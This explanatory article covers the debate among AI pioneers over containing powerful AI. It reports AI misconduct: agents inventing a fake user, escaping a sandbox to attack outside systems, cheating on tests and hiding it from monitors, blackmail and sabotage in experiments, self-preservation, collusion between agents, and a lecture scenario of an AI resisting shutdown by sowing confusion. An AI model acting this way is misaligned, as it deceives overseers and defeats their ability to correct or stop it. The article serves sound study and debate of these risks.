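# How AI's creators would contain the risks of powerful AI

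## Who AI's creators are and what they mean by containment

AI containment is any measure that limits what an AI system can reach or do, or who can build and hold one. Many of the people now calling for it helped create the technology. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than 400 colleagues called for a default rule to keep AI models that can hack disconnected from the internet (Kervin, 2026, *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*). Other researchers who contributed as much to modern AI, including Yann LeCun and Michael I. Jordan, reject the alarm or want different safeguards.

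### The people and what they built

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for their work on neural networks. A neural network is a program in which many simple units, stacked in layers, pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next, and changing the weights changes what the network computes. By the early 2000s, the three were among only a small group of researchers still committed to the approach, according to ACM (2019), which awards the prize.

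Hinton's best-known contribution is a 1986 paper with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams on backpropagation, a procedure that calculates how much each weight in a network contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. LeCun developed convolutional networks, which suit images, and trained one to read handwritten digits in the late 1980s. Bengio showed in 2000 how a network could represent a word's meaning as a long list of numbers. His group later introduced a form of attention, which weighs how much each part of a text bears on the others. Today's chatbots depend on all of these methods except convolutional networks.

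The wider field accepted neural networks after 2012, when Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, almost halved the error rate in a prominent image-recognition contest. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI. By the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he had worked on every version of GPT, the model family behind ChatGPT. Dario Amodei led work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, then left to co-found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Paul Christiano, also at OpenAI in those years, developed the method of training models on human feedback. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which set out the method, has six authors, including Christiano, Amodei and Shane Legg. Legg had founded the London laboratory DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Suleyman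 later moved to Microsoft.

Some of the creators shaped the field more through ideas and teaching than through products. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto laid the foundations of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which behaviour that scores well becomes more likely. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence. Jordan, who is both a statistician and a computer scientist, developed many of the probabilistic methods of machine learning, the broader discipline that includes neural networks.

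### How a model is made

Programmers write out the steps that ordinary software follows, but nobody writes the steps a neural network follows to recognise a cat or answer a question. Developers instead write a learning algorithm, supply data, and let the algorithm change the network's weights until the outputs are correct.

Building a large language model begins with pretraining. The network receives an enormous amount of text and, at each point, predicts the next fragment of a word. It assigns a probability to every possible fragment, and the lower the probability it gave to the one that came next, the worse its score. Backpropagation then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. After trillions of these predictions, the network has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help with prediction.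 At this stage it continues whatever text it is given, and it can continue a fraudulent email as fluently as a physics lecture.

Developers then train the model further to make it useful. In Christiano's method, people rate the model's answers, a second network learns to predict those ratings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model so that it gives highly rated kinds of answer more often. Where a computer can check the result, as with a sum or code that must pass tests, the checker can supply the score instead of the raters. Improvements increasingly come from this later training, according to the latest edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a finding highlighted in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Bengio chairs the international report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

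Developers turn a model that only writes text into an agent, a system that takes actions over many steps to complete a task, by connecting it to a program that runs the commands it writes. The model writes a command, the program runs it and returns the result, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. With access to a browser, an email account or a company's servers, an agent can book a flight or search a network for weaknesses. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models on whole tasks of this kind, scoring the outcome and letting the model work out the steps.

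Training leaves the developers with a file of many billions of numbers. The code that runs the model mostly multiplies those numbers together, and the same code would run a helpful model or a malicious one of the same design, so no line of the program contains a goal. The developers' intentions entered only through the scoring, which rewards behaviour regardless of what produced it. A model that tries to help and a model that tries to please its graders may earn identical marks for as long as the graders can tell good work from bad. At a public lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Hinton said that a system that produces answers people like is not necessarily pursuing the goals they intended. Field (2026) reported the lecture, at which Christiano also spoke, in *'Sock puppets'*.

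Christiano's example there came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Earlier in 2026 an agent running on Claude posted malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the project's maintainer got in its way, the agent invented a second user to argue that the request was reasonable. The episode is good evidence that training had not instilled the conduct Anthropic wanted, but much weaker evidence about what the model was pursuing instead. Christiano narrated it as a chain of thoughts about lying to the human. That may be right, but anyone who sees only the behaviour has to infer the aim. Researchers can look inside a network and identify some of the concepts it represents, which helps, but they cannot yet extract a reliable list of what it will try to bring about.

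### Four senses of containment

"Containment" covers measures that have little in common except their purpose. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) describes Hinton as joining 400 scientists who want a global AI containment body, but the phrase alone leaves open whether it would inspect computer networks, approve designs, control exports or halt research. Much confusion in the debate comes from people defending one of these measures and hearing criticism of a different one.

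One sense of containment is *confining a running system*. Operators leave the model unchanged and put a barrier between it and the world. The barrier may be a sandbox, which is a closed computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it, or an air gap, which completely separates the system from the internet. The October 2026 proposal to keep hacking-capable models offline is an example. Earlier that year, OpenAI agents had left their test environment and attacked outside systems, including those of the software company Hugging Face.

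Containment can also mean *designing a system so that its goals or actions are limited*. Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, for example, would explain and predict but have no goals of its own, so it would have no reason to try to get past a barrier. Alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, is also containment in this sense. A system with the right goals needs less guarding, but developers who cannot read a model's goals may not notice that they have instilled the wrong ones.

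*Limiting who can have a system* restrains people. A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers and sells only the answers can cut off a customer who abuses the model. It permanently gives up that power if it releases the model as open-weight, because anyone can then download, modify and run a copy outside any sandbox the company built. Suleyman organised his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* around containment. He uses the word broadly, but the book starts from the spread of powerful technology to many people.

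Finally, containment can mean *limiting how fast AI is built, or whether it is built at all*, which takes effect before the dangerous system exists. Amodei, for example, proposes pacing, which means slowing but not halting the gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. By November 2026 that call was so prominent that Kennedy (2026) joked, in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that Anthropic's new shareholders could not complain that they hadn't been warned.

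A measure that achieves containment in one of these senses can do nothing for the others. If a single company holds a powerful model and guards the weights well, few people have the model. But inside the company, it may be writing software with wide access to the company's systems, and some of that software may be for its own successor.

### From Turing's broadcast to the 2023 statement

People asked how to restrain computers almost as soon as there were working ones. On 15 May 1951 Alan Turing gave a talk on BBC radio called "Can Digital Computers Think?". Earlier in the same series, the physicist Douglas Hartree had reassured listeners by citing Ada Lovelace's remark that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. Turing granted that a machine does only what people order, but said it does not follow that "when we give it its orders, we know what we are doing". *Five 1951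 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) examines the BBC transcript that preserves this quotation. Turing also considered turning off the power at strategic moments, and thought that even if this kept the machines subservient, the human species would feel greatly humbled.

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener explained why the power switch might not be enough. By the time of *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), programs that learned from past games could beat their own programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener expected the human brain to keep an advantage at some level for a long time, but he thought machines could be dangerous simply by being faster than people, even if they were not cleverer. To stop a machine in time, a person needs a way to stop it and needs to know that it has to be stopped. If the machine works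 faster than anyone can follow, that knowledge comes too late. In one of his examples, a program maximises a bottle factory's output, and the owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have ended six months earlier.

Wiener therefore argued that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they need to be certain beforehand that the goal they gave it is the one they truly want, and not "a colorful imitation of it". This is containment by design, and Wiener asked for it because he doubted that confinement would work when machines act quickly. He closes the article by adding that nobody can simply assume that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better.

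I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In a 1965 article, Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines than they can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a passage that Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. Good's article opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine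 early. A writer for Gizmodo observed that people who cite the passage almost always leave that sentence out.

In those years, the question of who should be allowed to own such machines was hardly pressing. Maurice Wilkes, who gave the last talk in Turing's BBC series, told listeners that they could count the electronic digital computers then in operation on the fingers of one hand.

For decades afterwards, these worries stayed at the edge of a field whose systems could do little. That changed in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. On 1 May, news broke that Hinton, then 75, had left Google. Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his life's work and consoled himself with the excuse that someone else would have done it if he hadn't. O'Brien (2023) reported in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* that Hinton had left to speak more freely and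 had recently changed his mind about how well the systems could reason. Two days after the news broke, he told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that he was not sure a solution existed. Bengio, who had already signed a March letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models, said he largely shared Hinton's concerns but was more optimistic. Aidan Gomez, a co-author of the 2017 paper behind the "T" in ChatGPT, thought talk of extinction was detached from what the models could do and harmful to practical policy.

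On 30 May the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The center deliberately kept it short. Dan Hendrycks, its director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message, and that the aim was to unite experts who might disagree about particular risks and remedies. As a result, the text did not mention what the risks were, how to reduce them or who should do it, as the German broadcaster DW pointed out in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. A signature is therefore evidence that the signer took the possibility of extinction seriously, but it does not commit the signer to any of the four kinds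 of containment.

More than 350 people signed the statement at the start. They included Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Sutskever, Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Norvig and Barto, who each co-wrote a founding textbook, also signed. LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, did not sign, and the Center for AI Safety noted that no other leader from Meta had either.

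## Why some creators expect to lose control of AI

The 2023 statement gave no reason to expect that AI could cause human extinction. Hinton, Bengio and Christiano have since described one main route, loss of control, which is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Nobody has to build a malicious machine for this to happen. The argument has five premises:

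1. Training produces systems that behave as if they were pursuing goals.
2. Those goals match the developers' intentions only roughly, a failure that researchers call misalignment.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays in operation, has resources and controls its surroundings.
4. A more capable system pursues its goals more effectively, by these means among others.
5. People may be unable to correct the mistake once they notice it.

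Premises 1, 2 and 4 are empirical, and experiments on existing models already provide evidence about them. Premise 3 is mostly a claim about means and ends, though whether a real model acts on it is also an empirical question. Premise 5 is a forecast. Researchers can check how well corrections to today's models hold up, but nobody can safely run the decisive test. The argument needs all five premises, and even if they are all true, they show only that people may lose control.

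### How training could instil the wrong goals

On 11 September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents that summer, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* set out hypotheses about the causes of such behaviour. He explains that he uses "seek" and "try" as shorthand, much as people say that a plant seeks sunlight. Reinforcement learning produces a system that acts as though it were pursuing whatever earned it rewards, and describing it that way makes its behaviour easier to predict, whether or not it experiences anything.

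In this account, a model that learns to imitate its pretraining text picks up patterns of goal pursuit along with grammar, because the people who wrote the text had goals. Nobody chose these goals or has a list of them. Josh Marshall points out in Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)*, a commentary on Bengio's post, that people also juggle conflicting goals and look for loopholes. The training text therefore contains plenty of both.

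Reinforcement learning follows, and Bengio divides it into three kinds. The first trains the model to write out a private chain of reasoning before it answers, which helps it solve problems whose answers can be checked. The second, agentic training, teaches it to finish tasks by using software and dealing with people. The third, alignment training, rewards whatever human raters approve of, as in Christiano's method. Over many rounds, each kind favours a network that predicts the effects of possible actions and selects the ones that lead to success. The rewards stop when training ends, but the adjusted weights remain, so the system keeps behaving as if more rewards were coming.

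Training AI on human approval adds a goal that nobody has spelled out. An answer can please a rater by being right, but also by flattering the rater or leaving out something the rater would have objected to. Bengio's everyday example is sycophancy, where chatbots tell people what they want to hear, which often gets higher ratings than the truth. Most chatbot users have encountered it, and presumably no developer intended it, so it is good evidence for premise 2, though a fairly mild case.

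*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment. The experimenters gave seven models programming tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification. Two Claude models followed the specification. The other five models cheated to pass the test in 88% of comparable runs, and their reasoning often resembled the excuses of human offenders. Some called the tests "the source of truth", and others treated the rule against cheating as applying only to normal cases. When the experimenters added a single sentence saying which instruction had priority, no model cheated in 280 runs, and in 279 of them the model left the test failing and reported the conflict.

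The five models could behave honestly, and a developer who foresaw the conflict could have prevented the cheating with almost no effort by adding that sentence. But without it, the models usually chose the target that the tests measured over the one that people intended, and developers will not foresee every conflict.

How much each stage of training contributes is also uncertain. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), from a Google DeepMind team, reports that many safety-relevant traits of Google's Gemini models come from supervised fine-tuning. In this stage, a model learns to copy example answers, often from a teacher model. One of these traits was blackmail in a test scenario that the researchers describe as highly contrived. Filtering out the bad examples worked surprisingly poorly. For some small sets of prompts, dropping the examples left the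 trait in place, while swapping in answers from a different teacher removed it. The researchers still do not know exactly which features of the data carry such traits.

That strongly supports premise 2, since the developers had instilled a trait they could not locate. It complicates premise 1, because some conduct that looks like a goal-seeker's strategy may be a habit the model copied from its teacher. The finding leaves open how the teacher acquired the habit. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a given trait more common. The paper describes current discussion of the subject as dominated by qualitative arguments, and Bengio's account is one of these.

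### Why almost any goal makes survival and control useful

An agent that books flights cannot book any after someone switches it off. Staying in operation is therefore an instrumental goal, one that helps achieve almost any final goal. Bengio's other examples are learning about the world and gaining control over it. He uses instrumental goals to explain tests in which models appeared to act to preserve themselves, for instance after learning that a new version would replace them. A system can come to seek survival because of its other goals, even though nobody gave it that goal. He adds that models may also pick up self-preservation by imitating human writing, where it is a pervasive theme.

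If self-preserving behaviour comes mainly from imitation, developers might reduce it by changing the examples, and it need not grow as models improve. If it comes from means-ends reasoning, it should strengthen as models get better at planning, and even careful editing of the training text would not remove it. It is hard to tell which explanation is right from cases of attempted blackmail, particularly as the Gemini work found that a teacher model can pass this behaviour on to a student model.

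Hinton illustrated his version of the argument with an example in an interview with *The Atlantic*, reported by Ma (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. People ask an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI concludes that the best method is to get rid of people. A really smart one works out that the people who set the task wanted a better world to live in and probably did not mean for it to kill them. Greater intelligence thus prevents the misunderstanding, but a smarter system can still derive subgoals that help it reach the assigned goal, such as surviving long enough to finish. Hinton said that a system much smarter than people would often take control from them "because that's the way to get stuff done".

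He concedes that a more intelligent AI might be safer if it cared mainly about human well-being, but he thinks today's systems mainly pursue whatever goal people give them. According to Field, he said at the Toronto lectures that the central difficulty is that being intelligent and wanting what people want are "two very different things".

Bengio explains cooperation between agents in a similar way. Agents with overlapping goals each get further by communicating and coordinating, so in Bengio's view collaboration follows from reward-seeking. However, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, documented agents that gave up their own chance of completing a task to benefit the group, according to i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026). An agent that sought only its own reward would have no obvious reason to do that.

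Training may be a simpler explanation. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI had trained the main model in the Hugging Face incident to collaborate with other agents, and that this training reinforced the communication channels the agents improvised. The agents may therefore have cooperated because cooperation had been rewarded before, without working out again that it would benefit them. Either way, cooperation makes agents harder to supervise. A group can divide a harmful plan into steps that each look harmless, and a monitor that checks one agent at a time may miss the plan.

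### More capable systems, in many copies

Bengio's account of training makes premise 4 more than a definition of a capable system as one that gets things done. He describes training as producing a system that approximately searches for the actions most likely to achieve its goals, and he expects larger models trained for longer to search better. Better search helps when the goal is right, but if the goal is slightly wrong, it also finds better ways to satisfy the goal as stated rather than as intended. Hochberg connects this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target.

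Another reason Hinton thinks digital systems could overtake people is that they can share what they learn more efficiently. A model is a file of numbers, so its owner can run many identical copies and let each learn from different material. Merging the resulting changes then gives every copy what all of them learned. People have to explain what they know to one another a sentence at a time, and much gets lost.

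In an interview in Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Jordan summarises Hinton as believing that researchers have figured out how the brain works and can reproduce it in silicon, copy it at will, and combine what the copies learn. The result would be something like exponential growth and then superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Jordan says none of these steps is credible. That is too sweeping, because developers already copy models and combine what the copies learn. They routinely train a large model by giving different data to many processors that hold the same weights and then pooling the adjustments. The sharing argument also works whether or not the network resembles a brain. Jordan's doubts about the last step are stronger, because copies that all learn much the same thing add little to one another, so pooling their experience does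 not guarantee exponential growth.

### Whether developers could correct the mistake

Bengio has warned that penalising bad behaviour in training until it stops may select for systems that do not get caught. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026), which Bengio co-wrote, analyses an agent that earns reward for accomplishing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects that it has broken a safety rule. If breaking the rule still earns more reward on average, training can favour an agent that treats the rule as an obstacle and ignores what it reveals about people's intentions. More training can then make the agent better at evading the monitor, and so less safe. A better monitor helps, but the agent can keep learning to evade it, and with a sufficiently capable system even one failure to catch a violation might do unacceptable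 harm.

When the researcher Ofria eliminated digital organisms that replicated faster than their parents, the organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating while it lasted. Hochberg, who works at an institute for evolutionary science in Montpellier, built a mathematical model to find out when penalties on an AI system would similarly lead it to hide the penalised behaviour. In the model, an agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way or report that a task is impossible. All successful cheating earns the full reward until a penalty is introduced, which withholds the reward whenever a monitor detects cheating.

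Suppose, using invented numbers, that success is worth 1 and that effort subtracts 0.3 for honest work, 0.05 for cheating and another 0.05 for hiding the cheating. The monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 40% of concealed cheating. On a solvable task, open cheating then earns 0.05 on average, concealed cheating 0.5 and honest work 0.7, so the penalty succeeds in making honesty the best choice. On an impossible task, honest work earns nothing and concealed cheating still earns 0.5, so the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating to deter it. An agent that is unsure whether it can solve a task does better by cheating and hiding it once the chance that the task is impossible exceeds about 29%.

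Bengio's warning therefore holds only under some conditions. A penalty can restore honest work when the agent is confident of succeeding, but when the agent is not, it can lead the agent to hide its cheating. The monitor may then raise fewer alarms, and the developer may conclude that the penalty worked. Hochberg also finds two changes that do not always favour concealment. Developers can remove the reward for cheating whether or not they detect it, for example by repairing the flaw that made it possible, or they can reward an honest report that a task cannot be solved. OpenAI has announced a version of the second change. Hochberg adds that the Hugging Face incident does not show that training had selected for concealment.

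Google's evidence on this point came from an accident. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, which developers read for signs of trouble (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the detailed figures. Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was cheating much less. But features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

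In a comparable run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. In an earlier experiment that Hochberg cites, researchers penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating. After prolonged training, it still cheated but no longer revealed its intent. Neither result shows that the model planned to deceive anyone, because penalising certain words makes them rarer, and this alone can remove the evidence of cheating without stopping it. The Google run was also small and separate from any production model. Still, Google and OpenAI have both acted on the risk. Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and OpenAI leaves the rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample.

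Testing a system before release has a related weakness. Baum argues that an agent that can tell alignment training from task training can learn to follow safety rules only during alignment training. Anthropic saw something similar after its researchers told models how to cheat and trained them in real coding environments. The models learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to write a detector for such cheating, the main model tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. After standard safety training, the models behaved well in conversation-like tests but remained misaligned when they worked as agents.

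Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, discussed the remaining remedy, shutting the system down, in three lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. He opened by saying he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes his definition of a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and "call[ing] the shots", with anyone who tried to stop them, even an American president, as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during such a transition, or soon afterwards if people could not keep the environment habitable. He said human self-determination would end even if people survived.

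The second lecture explained how a system might prevent a shutdown. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that the system could recruit human allies or set people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government took drastic action, the system could spread confusion, and ordinary people would not know whether the problem was the AI itself or a government or technology company abusing it. In the third lecture, Christiano said that systems can notice when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour in response.

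Nobody has observed an AI system dividing a government from its public, but this scenario makes premise 5 more plausible. The system would only have to delay a decision that people already find hard to make, rather than overpower anyone, and the disagreements it would exploit exist today.

### LeCun's and Jordan's objections

LeCun disputes several parts of the argument. At a press event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that an AI takeover is science fiction and that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, according to the iNews24 report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He said that outside mathematics and software development, today's systems only reproduce knowledge people have accumulated, and that they do not understand the physical world well enough. He therefore denies that any existing system has the capability premise 4 requires.

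That may be true of today's AI, but software is a large exception. Software runs banks, power grids and the AI companies themselves, and an agent that is good with software can do a great deal without understanding how objects fall. LeCun also doesn't think the limits are permanent. In Seoul, he called for a completely new kind of AI that predicts what will happen next and can do things nobody trained it to do. If that research succeeds, his objection will no longer apply.

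He also expects progress to come gradually and in many areas, so that no AI with superhuman powers could suddenly appear and rule over people. This is an objection to premise 5, because gradual progress gives people time to find and fix mistakes. It is a good objection to scenarios in which an ordinary program becomes all-powerful overnight, but Christiano's scenario does not depend on a sudden jump. He told his audience that the previous three to six months had looked roughly like what he would expect before a disaster. Slow progress helps if the warning signs stay visible and people respond to them, and the Google run is a small example of warning signs fading while the behaviour continued.

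LeCun bases his confidence partly on a comparison with aviation, saying that with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. He is in effect denying premise 2, or at least claiming that engineers can close the gap between intended and actual goals. Fine-tuning does prevent many dangerous answers, but the Anthropic models give reason to doubt that it also prevents dangerous actions, since they behaved well in conversation and badly as agents. AI also differs from aircraft in that a model may behave differently when it is being inspected.

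LeCun has also long disputed premise 3, arguing that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He says people seek power over one another because evolution gave a social species that drive, and a machine would have it only if someone built it in. Hinton agrees that intelligence and desires are separate, so the argument for losing control does not assume such a drive. A system could seek control because it helps with its task, just as a person who doesn't love money still needs some to buy a house. LeCun can answer that developers could give a system goals and limits that make seizing control useless or impossible. The disagreement then comes back to premise 2 and whether developers can specify those goals and limits accurately enough.

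Jordan's objection is broader. He calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and thinks the dominance of such talk harms technology and young people. In effect he rejects the extrapolation in premise 4, from systems that do some things well to systems that outperform people at nearly everything. His complaint is fair against anyone who treats superintelligence as certain to arrive. But the argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, because a system that was better than people only at hacking, persuasion and planning could still be very hard to shut down.

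He also disputes the evidence for the first two premises. He thinks the summer's incidents show bad engineering, because OpenAI let its agents act without restrictions and encouraged the behaviour, and that observers then presented the result as frightening. The experiment with the clarifying sentence partly supports him, since unclear instructions caused the cheating there and good practice removed it. Bengio would accept part of this, as he holds developers accountable for what their systems do and says a different way of training could correct the problem. They disagree over whether ordinary engineering discipline is enough when nobody can inspect a model's goals directly.

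Jordan compares AI companies unfavourably with chemical engineers, who would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. Chemical engineers also put dangerous reactions inside vessels strong enough to hold them, so someone who took the comparison seriously would probably want AI companies to contain dangerous AI systems too.

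## How much weight the creators' warnings carry

Hinton and LeCun shared a prize for the same work but disagree about how dangerous AI is, so having built AI cannot by itself make someone right about its dangers, though it may make them better informed. Bengio argues, as Dong Jing (2026) reported for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, that scientists at the leading companies usually notice a risk months before the public gets the model that poses it. That is a good reason to listen to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, but a weaker one to listen to Hinton, who left Google in 2023.

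Even insiders have no experience with the systems they fear most. According to *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026), Hubinger considers the risk from current models low but worries about later systems that improve themselves. Knowing how training works helps someone judge whether those systems will have the wrong goals, but is much less help in judging whether a government would shut one down in time.

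Aidan Gomez, who dismissed talk of extinction in 2023, now calls today's models the most powerful cyberweapons ever created. But he blames the summer's break-ins on weak container security, not on any drive towards autonomy in the models. He and Hinton broadly agree about what AI can do, which is their area of expertise, but disagree about the implications.

### What the probabilities refer to

People in the industry call their personal estimate of the probability of an AI disaster p(doom). Some of them mean human extinction, and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes this difference and is the source of the estimates below from Amodei, Elon Musk, LeCun and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Christiano's comes from *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction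 warning* (Chivers, 2026), and Hinton's September answer to the BBC comes from *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (The News International, 2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave his in a CBS interview covered in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026).

| Who | When | Event | Time span | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | August 2026 | Societal collapse or extinction (reports differ) | Coming decades | 10–20% |
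| Hinton | 9 September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | 10% "seems not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Hubinger | 9 September 2026 | AI kills all humans | "Within the next decade" | ">10%" |
| Christiano | September 2026 | "Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | "The very near term" | "Meaningful risk" |
| Amodei | By September 2026 | A catastrophic outcome | – | 10–25% |
| Musk | By September 2026 | "Doom" | – | About 20% |
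| Yampolskiy | By September 2026 | "Doom" | – | 99.99% |
| LeCun | By September 2026 | "Doom" | – | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |
| Huang | September 2026 | The end of the world | By 2030 | "0% chance" |

Averaging these estimates would be meaningless because they cover different outcomes and different periods. People could lose control of AI without dying out, so Christiano could put the chance of losing control far higher than Hubinger puts the chance of extinction without the two disagreeing. An estimate can also be higher because it covers a longer period. If both of Hinton's answers refer to extinction, they are consistent only if at least half of the risk in the coming decades falls within the next ten years. He may well believe that, since he told the BBC that he used to think such a disaster was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less, according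 to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026).

The estimates may also differ because they rest on different assumptions about what people will do. Someone who expects governments to heed the warnings can give a low figure while agreeing that AI is dangerous. It would then be a mistake to cite that figure as a reason to ignore the warnings.

Some of the confusion comes from the reporting. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) describes Hinton's 10 to 20% as the chance of societal collapse, while Constantin describes it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity. The News International quotes Hinton calling 10% "not unreasonable" and, in the same article, says he endorses a figure of over 10%. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) objects that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them, then gives Hubinger's deadline as 2030 instead of 2036.

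Shendruk's main objection is right, and Hinton agrees with it. In August he told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Wood (2026) reported in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* that Hinton, speaking to ABC Radio in Australia in September, put the probability well above 1% and well below 99%. His considered position is therefore that range, and 10% is a round number within it.

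### Huang's attack and Hinton's reply

On Ezra Klein's podcast on 23 September 2026, Huang said that Hinton's 10% was "not grounded on science" and that "all of his predictions have been wrong". He added that such forecasts do harm because they could scare young people away from college. Huang is right that no data or tested model produced the number, but none produced the 0% he had given CBS a few days earlier either. Zero is also harder to defend than 10%, because it leaves no room for error.

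Hinton replied in the Guardian on 13 October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said nobody would get on a bus after hearing it had a 10% chance of crashing. Constantin reported that Hinton also claimed some successes, saying that rogue agents now communicate among themselves, an idea that had sounded far-fetched to most people a few years earlier.

The bus example doesn't depend on the exact figure that Huang attacked, since few people would board even at a 1% risk. But it understates the downside of refusing, because a passenger can wait for another bus, whereas a society that stops developing AI gives up whatever medicine or wealth AI would have brought. If one country stops, others may continue without it.

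The two men agree more about what AI companies should do than about what will happen. In the same podcast, Huang said that AI companies should not release systems they cannot control.

### The radiologists

Huang's main example is a 2016 talk in which Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. There are still many radiologists. According to the Chinese technology news site Kuai Keji (2026), Huang's explanation is that AI now analyses scans better than people do, but a radiologist's job is to diagnose and care for patients. He said faster scan-reading let hospitals treat more patients, so they needed more doctors.

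If Huang is right about that, the technical part of Hinton's forecast came true. Hinton's mistake was in inferring how hospitals would respond to what a network could do. He told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

*The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), a commentary from the conservative site Townhall, treats the episode as a reason to distrust AI warnings generally. The episode is a fair reason to distrust Hinton's 10% forecast of extinction, because that forecast also depends on predicting how institutions will respond to what AI can do. It has little bearing on whether training can instil the wrong goals, which researchers can test without relying on Hinton.

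One famous wrong prediction doesn't mean Hinton is always wrong. His decades of work on neural networks rested on a prediction that most of the field rejected, and he was right. He says he has also made the opposite mistake, by expecting dangerous AI to take much longer to arrive.

### Surveys and forecasters

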